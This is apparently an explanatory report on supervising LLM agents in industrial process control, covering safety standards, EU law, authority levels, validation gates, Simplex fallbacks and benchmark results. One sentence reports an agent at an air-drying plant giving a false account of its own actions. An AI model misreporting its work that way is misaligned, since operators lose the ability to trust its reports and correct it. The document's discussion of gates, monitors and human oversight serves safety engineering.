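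A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation. It is a technical specification, so it can set requirements, but following it is voluntary. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

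All three parts are to cover conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, as TR 5469 already does. This arrangement is the most relevant to an LLM supervisor because the safety case depends mainly on conventional equipment.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more direct advice on language models. Nine agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025, with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its Australian counterpart as lead authors. The guidance is voluntary, and its version history lists no revisions.

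The agencies write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can give operators false information that sounds plausible. They also hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety, so a company cannot pass that responsibility to a model.

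The advice is less strict for other decisions. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but they do not prohibit it. Their reasons include delay and the risk that a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where AI does change control logic, they suggest points at which a person has to step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

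Connecting an agent to control equipment adds a security exposure. The agencies prefer that data flow out of the control network to the AI, with no permanent connection back in. With a strictly one-way flow, a model can still analyse readings and recommend a setpoint, but a person has to enter it. This would rule out direct setpoint changes like those at the air-drying plant. The agencies also accept brokered connections, in which an intermediary controls the exchange, but they do not explain how a broker should handle commands going into the plant.

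The agencies advise returning to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails or its results fall below set limits. They also advise engineers to add the new types of failure to their existing safety procedures. Manual control is the weaker fallback, since the agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant without it.

The agencies advise companies to check first whether an established method would work, as Alhazmi's nine-rule script did for preventing trips. They also want logs that identify the AI separately from people and other machines. They suggest that operators ask for explanations of the AI's output, but consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI are good enough for industrial control.

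Their worked examples cover predictive maintenance, and one specifies read-only access to plant data. They set no limits or test requirements for an agent that changes setpoints.

### The dates in European Union law

Two EU laws contain binding rules on AI that affects the safety of machines. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive in January 2027. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI more generally and sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both laws and postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards were late.

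| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment, with a new definition of "safety component" |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in certain products, such as pressure equipment |
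| 2 August 2028 at the latest | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the move concerning because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards used to do. The law requires a consistent level of protection, but whether workers get it depends on the new requirements, which the Commission must put into effect by August 2028.

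### What counts as a safety component

Under the AI Act's new definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or automation is excluded, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the duties just by calling an agent an optimiser. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the date the exclusion takes effect for products.

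The Machinery Regulation defines safety components more narrowly, as parts, including software, that are sold separately to fulfil a safety function and that the machine does not need in order to work. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that an independent body must assess such a part if it has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The same applies to such systems built into a machine.

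The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training does not evolve in the ordinary sense. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it still counts as self-evolving, because its behaviour emerged from training rather than direct programming. A manufacturer that puts a fixed model into a safety function cannot be sure which reading an authority will adopt.

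Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act covers every plant. Under the regulation, machinery must have a drive system and at least one moving part, so a plain heated tank is not machinery, though a tank with a motor-driven stirrer can be. The regulation also exempts machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. A chemical reactor may fall outside both the regulation and the AI Act's list of utilities. The duties then depend on the equipment and on general process safety law.

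### When the duties reach a model that advises or acts

A model that only advises usually avoids the strictest duties. For example, a model that suggests an energy-saving setpoint counts as user assistance. But the AI Act defines a safety component by its purpose and the consequences of its failure, so a model can qualify without controlling anything. If a supplier sells a model to warn operators of dangerous overheating, it could be a safety component because its purpose is to reduce a risk to people.

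More of the rules apply to a model that changes setpoints, even if it has no safety function. When a manufacturer supplies the agent as part of a machine's control system, the Machinery Regulation requires that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer must also prevent the machine or an operator from changing settings in ways that could lead to such situations. If the system counts as self-evolving and can work with varying levels of autonomy, it must stay within its defined task, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If software performs a safety function in such a system, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

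A plant that adds an agent to a machine it already owns takes on the manufacturer's duties only if it makes a "substantial modification". This is an unplanned change that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that also needs certain new protective measures, such as guards that require changes to the existing safety controls. Adding an agent that works within the machine's existing setpoint range would often not meet this test.

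Supervisory use is the least settled case under the AI Act. If an LLM agent overheats the tank but an independent switch reliably cuts the power, it is unclear whether the agent's failure "endangers" anyone. A supplier could argue that the switch removes the danger, but an authority could reply that the switch sometimes fails and that the agent makes it act more often, as in the worked example. The amendment does not settle this, and TR 5469 and the joint guidance lack the legal force to do so.

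The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to most systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The 2026 amendment does not specify whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as such a change.

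## How designers limit what the model can change

Laws and standards leave much of an agent's design to the company that installs it. Nobody can yet show that a language model errs rarely enough for a plant to rely on it, so designers try to limit what an error can affect, mainly by choosing how much authority to give the model.

Suppose a factory rinses parts with water from the heated tank, and samples show the parts come out slightly dirty. The model outputs a recommendation to raise the setpoint from 60 to 63 °C. The system's design determines whether and how the setpoint changes.

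### One setpoint change under four designs

In the most restrictive design, the model can only read. A one-way link copies the plant's readings to a computer outside the control network. The link can be a data diode, which has a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can travel back. The model reports its conclusion about 63 °C to a process engineer, who may not read it until the next morning. Neither a faulty model nor an intruder on its computer can change the setpoint through this link, which is why the nine agencies prefer this design. But the engineer may believe a report that is wrong or already out of date. The delay can range from minutes to a day, which is acceptable for a slow quality trend but too long for an upset.

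In the second design, the control room displays the model's recommendation and the operator types in the new value. The model still cannot write to the plant, and typing gives the operator a moment to consider whether the value is sensible. However, the operator can mistype it, for example by entering 36 instead of 63. The change takes perhaps a minute if the operator is free, and much longer when many alarms are going off. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a training system for air-separation plants that worked this way without a language model. Its adviser recommended a value for each adjustable variable only when the trainee asked for help, and the trainee made every change.

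In the third design, software turns the proposal into a finished command, and the operator approves or rejects it. This removes typing errors and lets ordinary software check the command before anyone sees it. However, an operator can press a button with less thought than typing a number takes. The plant can also change while the command waits. If a fault starts heating the water, 63 °C may no longer be suitable. An approval should therefore expire, and the software should repeat its checks just before writing the value. In the earlier example of a supervisor with an effective delay of 70 s, a 50 s approval raises the delay to 120 s, so correcting a quality error takes about ten minutes instead of six.

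With bounded supervisory authority, a gate checks the model's value and, if it passes, software writes it to the PLC. Simple checks add almost no delay. The gate stops any value outside the limits, whoever is on shift, but it lets through every wrong value within them. If the laboratory mixed up its samples and the parts were clean, 63 °C still passes, and the mistake may go unnoticed for some time.

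*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) includes the model's level of authority in the test. It evaluates the model's proposed action separately from its diagnosis, because a model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend something it has no authority to do. The level can be advisory, supervised (a person approves the action) or constrained autonomous. Poor sensor data or site policy can reduce the model's authority during an incident, but the model cannot gain authority by arguing that the situation requires it. In one distillation case, the only acceptable answer is to refer the decision to someone else.

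A proposal has to pass every gate before it receives a score. Predicted physical consequences make up 30% of the score, so if the gates were only part of an average, a proposal with disastrous consequences could still score 0.70 by being perfect in every other respect. Misra and colleagues present the method and two example plants, but no results for any language model.

### Checks between the proposal and the plant

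Whichever design a plant uses, software can check a proposal before a person or the PLC receives it. The simplest check requires the model to return named fields, such as the setpoint, the new value and the reason, and rejects anything else. Vyas and Mercangöz consider formal verification of such formats critical for use in production. A format check does not test whether the value makes sense, so it would accept 630 °C as well as 63 °C.

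An allowlist names the setpoints the model may change. Schall adds checks against the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which the software stores as a network of connected equipment. These checks determine whether the named device exists, whether a controller can move it, whether the action is consistent with the state the device takes when it fails, and what the action would affect downstream. Together with a list of forbidden actions, these fixed checks caught every invalid proposal of the kinds they covered. Unsafe proposals were much more common in some scenarios than in others, so a model's good behaviour in one plant is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

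Range and rate limits restrict the value the model can set. Suppose the tank's setpoint is 60 °C, and it must stay between 55 and 65 °C and move by at most 2 °C at a time. The proposed 63 °C is within the range, but the step is too large, so the software can either reject it or trim it to 62 °C. Trimming would do no harm in the tank, but it could be worse than rejection where two settings have to move together, like reflux and boilup in the distillation column. Rosenthal instead used a rate limiter that spreads the change over time.

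A forward simulation predicts what the change would do. One of the gates in *OperAItor* measures how close each variable comes to its limit:

m = (L − s) / (L − s₀)

Here s is the predicted value, L the upper limit and s₀ the normal value. The tank has a normal temperature of 60 °C and an interlock at 85 °C, so m falls from 1 at 60 °C to 0 at 85 °C. The gate rejects a proposal if the 30-minute forecast crosses a limit, or if the smallest margin is more than 0.2 below what it would be without the action. Ignoring overshoot, a setpoint of 63 °C gives m = 22/25 = 0.88, a drop of 0.12, so the gate admits it. A setpoint of 66 °C would lower m by 0.24, so the gate would reject it.

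Two steps of 3 °C would both pass, however, because the second is compared with staying at 63 °C, the temperature after the first. Eight such steps would take the tank from 60 °C to 84 °C. An upper limit of 65 °C would stop this sequence at the second step, so a plant should keep its simple limits even if it also has a simulation.

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026), the August version of the chemical plant study, the validator blocks an action if the forecast pressure comes within a fixed margin of the interlock (25 kPa) and is at least 1 kPa closer to it than with no action. Reactor temperature has a similar margin of 3 °C. Vessel levels have no margin because vessels are meant to absorb temporary differences in flow, so the validator blocks a change because of a level only if it predicts a trip. All three trips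 that the models caused were on vessel levels.

Finally, the software needs a rule for what to do when no acceptable answer arrives. Gill and colleagues require a maximum time for finding a valid action, after which a person or a predefined safety mechanism takes over. In the tank, the PI controller keeps holding 60 °C. In Rosenthal's distillation experiment, a failed connection to the model ended the run without a retry or a substitute. This ensured that every result came from the stated configuration, but a working plant would need to keep its conventional controller running.

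### Fixed priorities between agents

Several agents can make conflicting requests even if each request is reasonable. Conventional control handles such conflicts with selectors. If one controller requests 70% heater power to warm the water and another caps it at 40% to protect the heating element, a MIN selector passes on the lower value, 40%. A MAX selector passes on the higher value, for instance to guarantee a minimum flow.

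*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) applies this principle to language models. In its design, each feedback loop has its own agent, which receives only that loop's variable, setpoint and priority rank. An orchestrator resolves conflicts with MIN and MAX selectors, and it also handles cases where one actuator has to take over from another.

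The researchers tested the design on dairy barn ventilation in a four-day scenario with mixed seasons. The agents ran Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, on a consumer graphics card without an internet connection, and acted every five minutes. The test produced a record that gives a reason for each action in an operator's words. It shows that such agents can run on inexpensive local hardware fast enough for supervisory control, but not that they control a barn better than the ordinary controllers they replace.

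Fixed priorities determine which request is applied, but that request can still be wrong. If the agent protecting the heating element misreads its data and allows 100%, the MIN selector applies the other agent's 70%, and the element overheats. Nogueira and Skogestad also tried a Claude model as a slower orchestrator. A model in that position could make the outcome of a conflict vary again, unless fixed rules are still applied last.

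### The Simplex architecture

The idea of guarding a complex controller with a simple one is much older than language models. Rosenthal traces it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control systems while they run. A new controller may perform better than the old one but be too complicated to verify. Simplex lets the new controller run but keeps a simple, trusted one ready, and switches over before it is too late for the trusted controller to keep the plant within its limits.

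The hard part is knowing when to switch. Suppose the trusted controller in the heated tank just turns the heater off, and the software decides every five minutes which controller to use. At full power the water warms by at most 0.5 °C per minute, and heat stored in the element adds another 2 °C after the power is off. To stay below the interlock at 85 °C, the software has to switch at

85 − 2 − 5 × 0.5 = 80.5 °C

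This calculation does not depend on how the complex controller works, so it would hold for a language model or for a program that picked heater powers at random. Misra and colleagues point to a later version, Black-Box Simplex, for controllers whose inner workings are unavailable, a description that fits a hosted language model well.

The guarantee depends on the maximum heating rate, the stored heat and a trusted controller that can keep the plant safe. Designers of LLM gates often copy the arrangement without establishing these things. For example, the distillation gate falls back on the last accepted target, which has not been proven to keep the plant safe.

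A tank is also an unusually easy case, because turning off the heater is always safe. In the simulated chemical plant, the reduced control beneath the models often tripped on its own, so the trusted controller would have to be the full conventional control. Engineers who have such a controller should ask why the model is in charge, especially since the simulated plant produced less under the models than under full control.

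### Five gates on one plant

*OperAItor* offers the most direct comparison of gates. Its simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The agents could start standby pumps, change setpoints and reduce production, but could not override the eleven interlocks. Without an agent, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop.

All the configurations first checked whether a command was executable. One had no further check, and another had a second copy of the same language model judge the proposal. A third simulated the next 30 minutes in a digital twin. A fourth applied rules that required the model to cite evidence from a trusted log, name the hazard, and show that it had the authority and had followed the procedure. The last added a forecast to these rules. GPT-5 nano ran under two schedules, one that let it act repeatedly while a fault lasted and another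 that called it only for new events. The other models used the event schedule.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano, events | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Time per decision, GPT-5 nano, events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 8 s |
| Second model as judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 20 s |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 118 s |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 28 s |
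| Rules and forecast | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 99 s |

The first five columns of figures show plant stops in 20 scenarios. Each scenario ran only once per configuration, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. With most models on the event schedule, the agent prevented about eleven stops without any gate, and adding gates made little difference. The gates had a larger effect when GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly and when the agent used the weakest model.

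In one scenario, the drum that collects condensed liquid from the column started to leak. Without a gate, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setpoint, which made the controller withdraw liquid faster. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. The command was executable and within range, so neither an allowlist nor a range limit would have stopped it. With the digital twin, the system reduced production and the demand for reflux, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

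The gate's rules seem to have helped Llama 3.2 in a different way. When a single pump failed, the model did nothing without the rules, but with them it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Filling in the required record may have guided it to that action, in which case the gate worked partly as a better prompt. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the checks.

The number of proposals a gate rejects is a poor measure of how well it works. With GPT-5 nano on the repeated schedule, the first proposal passed the digital twin's test for full recovery in only 3% of decisions. The configuration still did well because it could send the best imperfect action if the forecast outcome was better than that of doing nothing. The rule checks often rejected proposals for missing procedure steps or faulty citations, so a rejected action was not necessarily dangerous. In a separate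 test with deliberately inadmissible proposals, the rules blocked 12 of 20 cases.

The simulation paused while the agents and gates ran. With the digital twin, Mistral took an average of 405 s per decision. The plant stops about 414 s after the reflux pump fails, so in real time an average decision would have arrived about 9 s before the plant stopped.

### A forecast in place of a plant model

Many plants have years of recorded data but no accurate simulation. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, therefore tested proposals with TimesFM, a Google model that forecasts time series. They used recorded data from a water treatment test facility and added artificial attacks that raised the level in a tank. If the forecast exceeded 1,000 mm, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposed three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate μ (a negative number) and a duration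 δ. The software adjusted the forecast ŷ for each proposal:

new ŷ(t) = ŷ(t) + μ · min(t + 1, δ)

It then chose the proposal with the lowest peak. The whole cycle took 1.5 to 2.5 s. The paper reports that the system prevented a breach in 5 of 15 trials, compared with 4 and 2 when two other kinds of neural network made the forecasts.

These figures mostly compare the forecasts, because no valve moved and nobody measured a level after an action. The system using TimesFM predicted a breach in eight trials and found an action that removed it from the forecast in five. The second-place system predicted four breaches and removed all of them from its forecasts, so it did better by the share of predicted breaches removed.

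TimesFM also never predicted the effect of an action. The formula subtracts a straight line from an existing forecast, so draining always lowers the predicted level and filling always raises it. Gopali and colleagues describe how the check blocked proposals to add water, but a test for the minus sign would have blocked them too. They report that 16 of 24 proposals were rejected, which follows from choosing one of three proposals in each of eight trials. They acknowledge that the straight line ignores effects such as changes in inflow and suggest replacing it with a calibrated simulator.

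### When the gate and the agent share a mistake

A check is most useful if it fails in different circumstances from the thing it checks. In the simulated chemical plant, one simulator supplied the forecast in the model's summary, answered its queries about possible actions and then validated its choice. Alhazmi notes that the check therefore depends on the same source as the model's reasoning. If a simulator of the heated tank overestimated the heat lost to the room, it would lead the model to propose too much heat and the gate to approve it.

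The judge in *OperAItor* had a similar weakness because it was the same language model as the agent. A fixed limit on the measured temperature is much cruder, but it is affected only by errors in the thermometer, not by errors in the simulator or the language model.

Independent checks can still let harmful changes through. The distillation gate limited the damage from drifting targets but did not restore the specified purity, and the chemical plant's validator passed sequences of actions that together caused a trip. Li and colleagues partly address the first problem by accepting a new controller setting only if it improves performance and stays within its limits. A similar rule for setpoints would need a reliable measure of improvement, and the distillation agent went wrong because it misidentified what it was supposed to improve.

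### Whether human approval makes a system safe

Designers have good reasons to ask a person to approve changes. An operator may know things that are missing from the data, for example that a technician is working on the tank or that the thermometer has been unreliable since Tuesday. The operator can also notice that the model has raised the same setpoint four times today, which a gate that tests one proposal at a time would miss. If nobody answers the request, the setpoint doesn't change.

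Someone has to examine each proposal properly, and this takes time. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 144 proposals in a 12-hour shift. If a careful check takes two minutes, the operator would spend 4.8 hours of the shift on this one agent. Few control rooms could spare that time, and three such agents would require 14.4 hours of checking, which is longer than the shift.

Dangerous proposals would also be rare enough to catch an operator off guard. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator would see one about every seven shifts, after approving roughly a thousand good ones. The agent would make about 105 dangerous proposals a year, so even if the operator still caught nine out of ten, about ten would get through. That is about twenty times the rate that raised the requirement for the tank's safety switch to SIL 3, which was one every two years.

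Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Misra and colleagues warn that a wrong recommendation worded confidently can contribute to it, and that operators may ignore a correct one worded tentatively. They say their framework does not replace the studies with operators needed on automation bias, alarm fatigue and loss of awareness of the plant's condition. None of the plant and laboratory experiments with language models described so far measured how often an operator catches a wrong proposal, so the figure of nine out of ten used above is an assumption.

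The closest evidence on human approval comes from the Stuttgart tests, where raters gave high scores to GPT-4o's reasons for commands that were mostly wrong. The raters scored the reasons but did not decide whether to approve the commands, and they were not operators under time pressure. An agent can also give a false account of its actions, as one did at the air-drying plant, so an approval screen should show measurements and past commands taken directly from the plant's records.

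Operators can also lose skill over time. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, taking over when something goes wrong, and deprives them of the practice they need to do it. Alhazmi applies the argument to chemical plants, where operators may suddenly have to intervene in a process whose parts all affect each other. An operator who only approves the model's proposed changes gets little more practice than one who watches an automatic system.

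Human approval is therefore a useful extra check when proposals are infrequent, the process is slow and the operator has information the model lacks, but it isn't enough on its own to show that a system is safe. The Advanced Light Source comes close to these conditions when an operator reviews a script before an experiment, because the machine can wait. For small setpoint changes every few minutes, fixed limits are likely to be more dependable, and operators can concentrate on the unusual changes.

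### Doing nothing and handing over

Some designs stop the agent from acting unless there is a clear need. This suits a plant whose conventional control is already working well, such as the distillation column when it is meeting its specification. It is a bad default during a fault that conventional control can't handle. In *OperAItor*, for example, such faults stopped the plant 18 times when there was no agent. After four failed attempts, the judge and the rule checks made no change, but the digital twin could still choose the least bad proposal.

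The alternative is to hand the problem to an operator, which is sometimes the right choice. In four *OperAItor* scenarios, the column's condenser lost most of its cooling, and a search through the possible single actions found none that kept the plant within its limits. Misra and colleagues therefore count holding, verifying and escalating as valid actions, so a model is not penalized for declining to guess.

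Conventional controllers have a standard way to switch between manual and automatic control without a sudden change in output. Suppose an operator has set the tank's heater to 50% by hand, and the water is 2 °C below its setpoint. With a gain of 10% per degree, the proportional term is 20%. The controller therefore starts its integral term at 30%, so the total is still 50% when it takes over.

Passing on an understanding of the problem is harder, and there may be little time for it. In the four scenarios with lost cooling, the plant stopped 9 to 13 minutes after the first fault. If detecting the fault takes two minutes and the agent spends another two before handing over, the operator has 5 to 9 minutes left. The process may also keep getting worse after the handover. In one example from *Shadow operator*, a trainee handed control to an automatic supervisor, but the process responded slowly,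 so the reading that had caused concern kept rising before it returned to normal.

Software can hand over to an operator earlier to give them more time to respond, but the agent then covers less of the plant's operation. In the chemical plant, a conservative rule cut the share of time without a handover from 100% to 41%. The plant would then need an operator on call most of the time, but the operator would also stay in practice.
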